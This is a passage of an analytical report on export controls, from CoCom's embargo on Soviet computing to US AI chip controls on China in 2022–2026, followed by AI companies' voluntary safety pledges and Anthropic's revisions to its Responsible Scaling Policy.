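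One purchase comes close to testing what the Soviet Union could have done without the controls. A Japanese firm sold it a complete factory for plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory that withstands radiation, and handed over the plant in Yerevan in December 1976 with extensive documentation. The factory could make 120 million bits of memory a year but made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months. In its report, the CIA blamed poor Soviet metals. The Japanese firm had stopped making this type of memory in 1976.

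Cappiello (2010) gives the controls more weight in *Minding the Gap*, arguing that Western and Soviet policies together widened the computing gap far more than either side expected. In 1967, within months of the United States deciding to let Eastern Europe buy production lines for low-performance computers, the Soviet leadership chose to rely on foreign designs and moved resources away from its own research. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one."

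In Cappiello's account, however, the damage followed a relaxation of the controls, which made dependence on the West seem to have few drawbacks. Copying also guaranteed a lag, because Soviet engineers could not imitate an IBM machine until IBM had finished it.

Galeev and Sastry conclude in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that CoCom worked for practical purposes despite weak enforcement. None of these studies works out how many years of the lag the controls caused. Soviet computing would probably have been well behind even without the controls because of central planning. The controls probably added most to the lag where the Soviet Union could not buy a whole production line. The CIA thought that buying one, or obtaining detailed manufacturing knowledge, could temporarily narrow a particular gap.

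### Farewell, front companies and submarine propellers

In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence codenamed Farewell, gave the West documents on how the Soviet Union collected foreign technology. Twelve industrial ministries had requested the items they needed. Between 1976 and 1980 the collectors fully met more than 3,500 of these requests, about half the total. Soviet and East European intelligence services fulfilled most of those.

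By Soviet estimates, about 70% of the items were under Western export controls. The share stayed much the same from 1981 to 1985, when the controls were stricter. These figures come from the Soviets' own records, but the National Academies panel warned that officials may have exaggerated their successes to impress their superiors.

Much of the equipment came through front companies. Richard Mueller, a West German, reportedly had more than 75 of them at one point. In late 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven VAX computers, which were useful for designing chips. His firms bought them in the United States and routed them through South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German officials seized much of the shipment, but some of it got through.

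The Soviet Union then wasted part of what it acquired. Galeev and Sastry report that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer, and that such buyers often outbid one another.

The panel thought that a few smuggled computers or chips usually had little military significance, because an engineer cannot learn how to manufacture a chip just by seeing its layout. It made an exception for machines that make other machines, since even a few can raise the output or quality of a whole industry.

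In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers precisely. Unlike most smugglers, they did not route the goods through third countries. Norway's trade ministry listed Kongsberg's share as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's recorded the machines as older models that CoCom did not control. The suppliers were still adjusting the software at the Soviet site in 1984.

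Galeev and Sastry state that the sale made Soviet submarines quieter and therefore harder for the US Navy to track. Better propellers probably helped, but how much is uncertain. Before the machines arrived, the Victor III submarines of the late 1970s were already quieter than earlier classes. John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for the KGB, may also have alerted Soviet commanders to how easily the Americans could follow their boats. The United States imposed sanctions on both suppliers. Its response was stronger than to any other breach of CoCom's rules, partly because Americans were also worried about Japanese competition.

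### The cost to the United States and its allies

Allied governments accepted the ban on military goods but resented how the United States handled controls on other goods. Members had 18 days to decide on a request for an exception, and American officials regularly took longer. Foreign firms also needed an American licence to re-export American products, and some suspected that the delays were meant to help their American competitors. In 1978 President Carter stopped the American firm Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. He reversed his decision the following April, but a French firm eventually won the contract.

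In January 1987 the National Academies panel estimated that strict controls had reduced American firms' sales by $9.3 billion in 1985 and US employment by 188,000 jobs, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. A former Air Force chief of staff led the panel, whose members included a former defence secretary and former NSA director Bobby Inman.

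The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported the NAS panel's conclusion that the controls had not significantly improved American security and were having an "increasingly corrosive effect" on relations with allies. The panel wanted American rules to match those of the allies. *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls* reported that the panel was not calling for more technology to be sent to the East.

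Goodman led a second study, which helps to explain the lost sales. European executives had often told him that manufacturers bought Japanese components to avoid the American paperwork on resale, according to *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology* (1988). American firms therefore lost business in allied countries as well as in the Soviet bloc.

Pentagon officials rejected the 1987 findings. One of them, Stephen Bryen, called the controls "a very effective program" and said that weakening them would give the Soviet Union direct access to American technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987). The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cites a 1985 Pentagon estimate that Soviet acquisitions cost Western defence budgets $20 billion to $50 billion a year. The estimate covers technology the Soviet Union obtained, so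 it does not show how much the controls saved. If the estimate is accurate, controls that prevented even a modest share of further losses would have paid for themselves, but the National Academies panel found the Pentagon's 1985 study of these costs unconvincing.

### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

The collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe removed CoCom's purpose. According to the Heritage Foundation, the members agreed in June 1990 to lift many restrictions. They disbanded the committee on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in July 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia and several of its former allies.

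Members of Wassenaar agree on common lists and share information about exports, but each government makes its own licensing decisions, and none can veto another's sale. The allies no longer had a common enemy to justify an American veto, and after years of American objections and delays they had little wish to keep it. Russia, now a member, could also have used a veto to block Western exports.

### What the delay achieved

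Slowing Soviet computing could reduce only one of the four dangers, military use by the rival. Even that effect was narrower than the size of the lag suggests. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military projects, and that civilian users and East European allies bore most of the shortage. But its analysts thought the lag had probably stopped, delayed or weakened military systems that needed very fast machines, such as missile defence.

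Soviet engineers also worked around the unreliability of single computers by putting three in each intercontinental missile, and the CIA knew of no flight test that had failed because of these computers. The National Academies panel found that Soviet weapons in service were often as modern as Western ones.

The United States used its lead in computing to build better weapons, as the physicists of 1940 had used their secrecy. Leese (2023) argues in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* that the embargo and President Reagan's open demonstrations of computer-equipped weapons, which threatened the Soviet advantage in numbers, together put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to respond by adding more advanced technology to its own weapons, so the American lead did not ease the pressure to race.

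CoCom's members did not design it to prevent accidents or misuse by criminals, and it may even have increased the risk of a false alarm. The CIA expected slow disk drives to hold back Soviet military command systems, and a nuclear power with unreliable command computers is also a danger to its enemies. But the agency did not link the embargo to any actual false alarm.

Member governments mostly complied, as did the large American computer makers, which had the most sales to lose. Neutral Switzerland and Sweden cooperated informally. The Soviet Union still obtained many of the machines it wanted, usually years late, by copying, stealing or buying them. The CIA expected the remaining shortage to slow the Soviet economy, which could benefit Western governments but not Soviet civilians.

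## US controls on AI chips for China, 2022–2026

On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the controls are meant to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips that are critical for military advantage. The United States acted alone, whereas CoCom's members had agreed together on which goods to restrict for the Soviet bloc. It then drew in Japan and the Netherlands, which make some of the equipment, against their wishes.

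### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

AI chips have to be manufactured, whereas the physicists in Leo Szilard's circle could have mailed their discoveries to Paris. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that a small number of plants produce virtually all high-end AI chips. A handful of suppliers provide the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor and the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

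To train a frontier model, developers may also need 10,000 or even 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. That many GPUs need a large building and a lot of electricity, which makes them hard to hide. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips.

Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, also describes the weaknesses of chip controls. They can limit how many models a country trains and how many people it serves, but they can hardly stop a single army unit or criminal gang from using an existing model, which can run on a few GPUs. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given result, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year according to published estimates. Smuggled chips leave few records for officials to follow.

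### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

BIS scores chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China. They had roughly the same processing power as the A100 and its successor, the H100, respectively, but didn't need a licence because their connections to other chips were slower.

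In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection test with one for processing power per unit of chip area, which ended sales of both chips. BIS also stopped Chinese companies from ordering through overseas affiliates, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H200's processing power but very fast memory, so it was weak for training models but good for running them once trained.

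The table shows what Chinese customers bought legally under each version of the rules. The figures are estimates based on Epoch AI research group data, from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. A chip's "H100 equivalent" is its peak speed divided by that of an H100.

| Nvidia chip | On sale to China until | Estimated number bought | H100 equivalents |
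|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

In the first year of controls, Chinese firms bought more than twice as much computing power in A800s and H800s as they had in A100s during the previous two years. The 2022 rule thus did little to restrict supply.

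Other rules aimed to stop China from making its own substitutes. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its controls on chipmaking machines in a companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). In December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines, and extended its jurisdiction over equipment made outside the United States, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

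In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a worldwide export licence requirement, with easier terms for 18 favoured countries and limits on how many chips many others could receive. The rule also controlled the weights of advanced models. Companies were to comply from 15 May, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

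The Trump administration changed course several times on chip sales to China. It banned the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that July. In August Beijing warned Chinese firms against buying it, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). In December 2025 the administration agreed to let approved customers buy the much stronger H200 if the US government received 25% of the price. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), sales of a chip to China could not exceed half of what the maker sold to American users, and could not take factory capacity away from those users. According to the Compute Law Blog, the new ceiling for case-by-case review is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, and the H200 is below it.

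*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that under the rules in force for most of 2025, Nvidia's best chip had 23.6 times the processing power of the best one it could export to China. US approval of H200 exports cut the ratio to 3.54, the same as under the 2022 rules. However, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying H200s, and in November 2026 Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them, according to the Hürriyet Daily News.

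### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that couldn't import the best chips rented them in other countries, especially Malaysia. BIS had long advised that supplying computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, because the user doesn't receive a chip. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 largely reverses that position. According to WilmerHale's legal analysis, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the main requirement is that suppliers must get a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of such companies count too.

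An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. The diffusion rule would have let firms export more than twice that without a licence. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting the work between sites. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule also covers computing that an intermediary uses to train models for a Chinese company.

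Chips installed before the rule can fall under it if the operator starts renting them to Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that operators already above the threshold must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. BIS will decide case by case and has not published its criteria.

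To curb smuggling, the US also requires suppliers to get a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the purpose, unless the buyer is American-owned and the supplier reports monthly. A similar requirement covers chips going to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. Another rule, aimed at Chinese chip design, requires factories that make or package advanced chips to get a licence before shipping certain chips designed by companies BIS has not approved.

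The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products, services or content, provided the supplier reports the arrangement. ChinaTalk notes that the company running the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, earns 69% of its revenue from a firm with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. If BIS interprets the exemption broadly, much of the rented computing could continue. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

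BIS may also lack the authority for parts of the rule. It supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, but Congress has not passed it, and the law firm WilmerHale considers BIS's authority unclear without such a law. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule's drafting, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it. Critics accuse the department's head of stalling a crackdown on smuggling.

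### How much computing power China has

Neither government publishes a count of China's AI chips. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that China had access to 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity. Epoch AI estimated that the leading chip designers had supplied about 20 million worldwide, which puts China's share at about 14%.

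A second ChinaTalk writer, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, worked from demand and reached almost the same number, 2.8 million H100 equivalents. He estimated that serving China's AI users kept 237,000 H100 equivalents running continuously. He then allowed for idle time and added a training cluster, which gave an installed base of 558,000. To get from there to 2.8 million, he assumed that only 20% of all China's chips were in use at any moment. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because his plausible range for the share in use was 10% to 30%, which would give a total between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

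Epoch AI instead used customs and production records to estimate where new hardware went. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, reports that the United States received about 72% of the AI computing power supplied between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10%. The American share rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's method counts a chip in Malaysia as outside China even if a Chinese company rents it, which helps explain why ChinaTalk's figure for China's share is higher.

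Huawei, China's leading chip designer, produces far less computing power than Nvidia. An analysis of the two companies' plans, cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), put Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's total processing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Del Sozzo and colleagues give similar figures of 5.3% for 2025 and 2.2% for 2027. The percentage can fall even while Huawei's output grows, because Nvidia's output is growing faster. Huawei planned to make around 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, well short of demand, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times.

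The estimates of chip smuggling are the least certain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated a median of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90% range from about 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk ran a similar simulation, which combines many random draws from plausible values, and got a median of 312,000 H100 equivalents for 2025. Together, the two medians nearly equal all the computing power China had bought legally. In one very large case, US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

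In November 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's computing power and a third of what was suitable for training frontier models, or roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents. Those figures imply a Chinese total of at least six million. That is more than double the April estimate, partly because ChinaTalk had built a new model, and it calls the numbers illustrative. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimated in October that renting could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027.

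ChinaTalk also calculated how long the new rule would delay China in reaching a given level of frontier computing. By the end of 2028, the delay would be a little over a month for every tenth of the rented computing that the rule stops, or five or six months if it stops half. About half the uncertainty in the model comes from not knowing how much the rule will stop.

### The gap between the models

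China's models are much closer to America's than its computing power would suggest. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a summary on an investment site, reports an IFP estimate that American models lead by about 6.5 months, based on an Epoch AI index that combines many tests of ability. IFP calculated that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute should produce a 13-month lead, and that Chinese laboratories close about half of that gap through distillation, or training on the outputs of American models.

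A simple formula shows how an advantage in chips turns into months. If the leader has R times the follower's computing power, and better algorithms divide the computing needed for any given result by g each year, the follower reaches the same result after

T = ln R / ln g years

With R = 16, the delay is about 30 months at the lowest published estimate Barnett cites (g = 3) and about 8 months at the highest (g = 60). IFP's 13 months corresponds to a g of about 13. The formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes that both sides learn of new algorithms at the same time and that the follower adds no chips. But it shows that a given advantage in chips produces a shorter delay when algorithms improve faster.

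The gap between American and Chinese models looks smaller on other measures. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7% in March 2026, based on a ranking in which people choose between two models' answers. The top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model had 1,464. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Under the usual formula for such rankings, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. In February 2025 the gap was only 5 points. People may also fail to notice differences on tasks they can't judge. A joint US–UK assessment found Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, well below the latest American models in cyber skills, despite its high place in public rankings.

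Reports of delays at Chinese laboratories have increased since the remote-access rule. Zhipu (Z.ai) missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, and the launch could slip into 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months but expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all its overseas computing. In that case, its next model, Kimi K4, might appear around mid-2027.

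These accounts come from unnamed sources, and the rule is only part of the explanation. One source blamed Zhipu's missed date partly on better American defences against distillation. The rule had been in force for only a week when the story appeared, so it can hardly have delayed a model due that month by much. Moonshot's longer interval is a forecast that assumes it loses all its access.

The coming months offer a better test of the rule's effect. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and the internet company Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. If Moonshot falls behind after February 2027 while laboratories less dependent on those centres keep pace, the rule will be a likely cause. American defences against distillation could still distort the comparison because they affect some developers more than others.

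### What Chinese executives and officials say

Martin Lau, president of the internet company Tencent, told investors in November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay Tencent's next models. Alibaba warned that its expansion abroad could suffer. Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, told the news agency AFP that the chip rules and the action against distillation together amounted to a short-term "total lockdown". His widely shared article about the industry's "darkest hour" later disappeared from the internet.

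Beijing called the rule "economic coercion", and China's commerce ministry described it as an abuse of export controls. Anthropic argues that the Chinese voices calling the controls futile are mainly officials and state media, who probably hope to influence American policy. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company, who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

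The executives are better witnesses than the officials, because they know what their companies lack and gain little by telling investors that their products will be late. But they still have reasons to overstate the chip shortage, which gives them an excuse for slow progress and may bring state aid if they complain about it. Lau also told investors that Chinese companies would rely on domestic chips in the long run and that the chip industry was progressing fast.

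Chinese developers' behaviour supports the claim that they are short of computing power. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers soon after releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026, and in October it apologised for limiting use of an update. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, has restricted its chatbot since mid-November to free computing power for training, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the newspaper that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked computing power. Popular American services also run short of capacity at times, so these limits show only that Chinese companies would use more chips if they had them.

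### The case that the controls work

Anthropic makes the fullest case for the controls. It argues that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but are held back by a lack of computing power. In its view, they have kept up only by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models, and closing those routes could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic also argues that efficiency is no substitute for chips, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

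ChinaTalk supports the November rule for similar reasons. It cites Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, whose analysis suggests that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories show signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The laboratories could have obtained those chips only by renting or smuggling them. If DePue is right, these models are not evidence that China can build leading models without restricted chips.

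Anthropic has a strong commercial interest in this argument. Chinese companies compete with it at much lower prices and want to buy the same scarce chips it needs. ChinaTalk has no comparable stake, though it has openly favoured tighter rules. The estimates of Huawei's output and IFP's comparison of models also support the argument, and neither comes from Anthropic, so the case doesn't rely only on Anthropic's claims. But the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic targets is a hope. IFP estimates that the lead would be 13 months without any distillation, which is near the bottom of that range.

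### The case that they backfire

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that three years of restrictions narrowed the gap by forcing China to build cheaper, more open and more self-sufficient AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that better algorithms increasingly matter as much as hardware, and that smuggling is hard to stop while demand grows. It proposes combining chip controls with checks on who uses cloud computing and models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China should stay dependent on American technology.

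Nvidia wants to sell chips, so its argument needs independent support. Graylin, a Stanford fellow, and Rosenwasser, who heads a consultancy, have no obvious stake in chip sales. Chatham House writes partly on behalf of American allies, whose AI plans suffer when Washington keeps changing its rules.

Efficiency is their best-known example. DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s and clever programming to build a model that rivalled American ones at low cost. But the H800 was legal and had nearly the full power of an H100, so this success shows more about the weakness of the 2022 rule than about what Chinese engineers can do without good chips. American developers can also use published efficiency gains, and they have more computing power. Chatham House is still right that efficiency limits what the controls can achieve. Any dangerous ability eventually takes so little computing power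 that a country with few chips can develop it, so the controls can delay China's access to it but not prevent it.

The evidence so far favours the controls on the question of Chinese self-sufficiency. China was spending heavily on its chip industry years before 2022, and Huawei's output is forecast to fall as a share of Nvidia's. Yet the pressure has had some effect. In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, failed, and had to delay the release. By November 2026 it was training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. Success would be good evidence that domestic chips can support frontier training, although Huawei would still have to make many more of them. Triolo expects 2027 to be the critical year.

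Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy H20s and H200s weakens Huang's argument. A government that discourages purchases of better American chips will probably pursue independence whether or not the United States sells them. Graylin and Rosenwasser see the same reluctance as a sign that China does not put building the best possible model above every other goal. If they are right, threatening to withhold chips gives Washington less leverage than many Americans think.

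Their strongest evidence concerns open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the share of traffic going to Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to a cheaper model, so the figure is higher than China's share of the whole market, and Anthropic reports that businesses still mostly prefer closed American models. But the controls probably encouraged open release. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* explains that a laboratory without enough chips to serve its customers can publish its model and let foreign companies run it.

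It is less certain that the gap narrowed. In the popular ranking, it grew from 5 points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Epoch AI's index has consistently put Chinese models months behind over the past year. Neither measure shows how far behind China would have been without controls. Since Chinese engineers complain of too little computing power, the controls have probably slowed China by some months, and China has probably made up much of that time through smuggling, renting and distillation.

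### Did anyone spend the lead on safety?

Anthropic's case for an American lead is partly about safety. The company argues that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, American companies will rush out products without proper precautions and governments will hesitate to regulate. A longer lead would give both more time, but this would improve safety only if companies used it to take precautions and governments used it to regulate.

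The best example of such use is the early access that Anthropic gave selected companies to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. That head start would have been much less useful if a Chinese laboratory had already released an open-weight model with the same skill. But the head start lasted only months and covered one kind of danger, and the model's limited release did not stop Anthropic from developing its successors.

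There is little sign that the industry as a whole slowed down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly that summer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He would hardly have needed to if companies had already been using their lead to slow down for that purpose. Amodei has an interest in presenting Anthropic as careful, but his admission applies to Anthropic too.

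According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. But he also insists that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead over China. IFP puts the US lead at 6.5 months, which is less time than he wants. On these figures, even a perfect crackdown on distillation would barely allow for one extra year.

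The US government has not proposed using its lead to work on safety either. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". When the administration gave up part of the hardware lead by approving H200 sales to China, it asked for a quarter of the sale price in return. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would allow a slowdown, and nobody had a clear answer. Without an agreed figure, supporters of the controls can always argue that the lead is still too short.

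### Who complied, and what it cost

The large American chip companies have mostly followed the rules as written, though Nvidia repeatedly designed chips just below the limits. Companies have been more cautious since the November rule. Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and Moonshot reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Oracle had already cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials objected. Some intermediaries were less cooperative, and prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

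China never completely lost access to advanced chips, but it couldn't get enough of them. It could buy the H800 within months of the first rule, and later smuggled or rented chips it couldn't buy. The shortage has probably limited its frontier training and has certainly limited the number of customers it can serve, but the effect on the Chinese military, the official target, is unclear. Anthropic cites the army's purchases of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Triolo had argued in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) that the companies building China's most advanced models were civilian, with few or no links to the military. The army can in any case run an open-weight model on a few chips, much as the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important weapons.

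The controls may have increased the risk of misuse by criminals and terrorists. If a shortage of chips led Chinese laboratories to publish model weights, it also gave anyone access to models whose safeguards can be removed. Anthropic says these laboratories now tend to keep their best models private, so this effect may fade. The controls also haven't visibly reduced the pressure to race. DeepSeek responded to its chip shortage by shifting computing power from its users to training.

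Triolo puts the cost to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars but doesn't show how he reached that figure. Some of the chips that China couldn't buy went to other customers, since American demand was also growing fast. China's retaliation is easier to document. By May 2025, China had restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths, and Triolo expected the first losses to come from production stoppages at electric-vehicle makers and other manufacturers.

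## AI developers' safety pledges and the 2026 call to slow down

Chip controls slow Chinese developers but not American ones, who can move as fast as their money and electricity allow. For most of the past decade, almost the only restraints on frontier development in the United States were the developers' own promises.

### From GPT-2 to the Seoul commitments

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it released only the smallest of four versions. It published larger ones in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Three months earlier, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had put a model of the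 same size online after training it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, but no leading developer stopped, and Musk launched his own AI company that year. Most signatories were asking other people to stop, unlike the biologists who signed the Berg letter in 1974, who had offered to give up their own experiments.

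Amodei later wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. But the letter had proposed using the six months to write shared safety rules. OpenAI's leaders were still calling for such rules in November 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*.

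Governments preferred to seek voluntary commitments from AI companies. In July 2023, seven American companies made eight commitments to the White House, including outside testing before release and protection of unreleased model weights. Eight more companies joined that September, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced that Apple had joined in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries went further. They promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a company will apply at each level of model capability. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance.

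In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared 12 safety frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored the frameworks between 8% and 35%.

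Both teams could grade only what companies had made public. A company that protects its model weights well but does not disclose how would score badly on security, and a company with an excellent written policy might score well while ignoring it. The low scores are therefore better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor conduct. But outsiders cannot hold a company to its promise if they cannot see what it does.

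### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI.

The policy was a set of conditional promises. If a model reached a certain capability, such as the ability to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). It has applied ASL-3 to some models since May 2025. The ASL-3 safeguards include programs called classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development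 and deployment.

The promise always had an escape clause. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless development. The second version was much more permissive. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its capability thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. The promise was therefore only as strong as the protections of the least careful competitor. The clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund note that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

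Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the promise.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall short | Pause, subject to the escape clause | No promise to pause |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
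| Safeguards for future models | Specified two levels ahead | Specified one level ahead |
| Public reporting | Mainly reports on individual models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of non-binding goals |

Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they worked better and cost about the same. A less noticed change, which mattered more later in the year, concerned models that could do AI research. The old policy required the company to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It also turned the written explanation from a requirement into a recommendation to the industry. Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive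 named AI's growing role in AI research as his first reason for slowing down.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

The main argument is that the danger depends on what all frontier developers do, so if one stops while the rest continue, the world is hardly safer and the field loses one of its more careful members. If Anthropic were the one to stop, it would also lose influence and its ability to study the most capable models.

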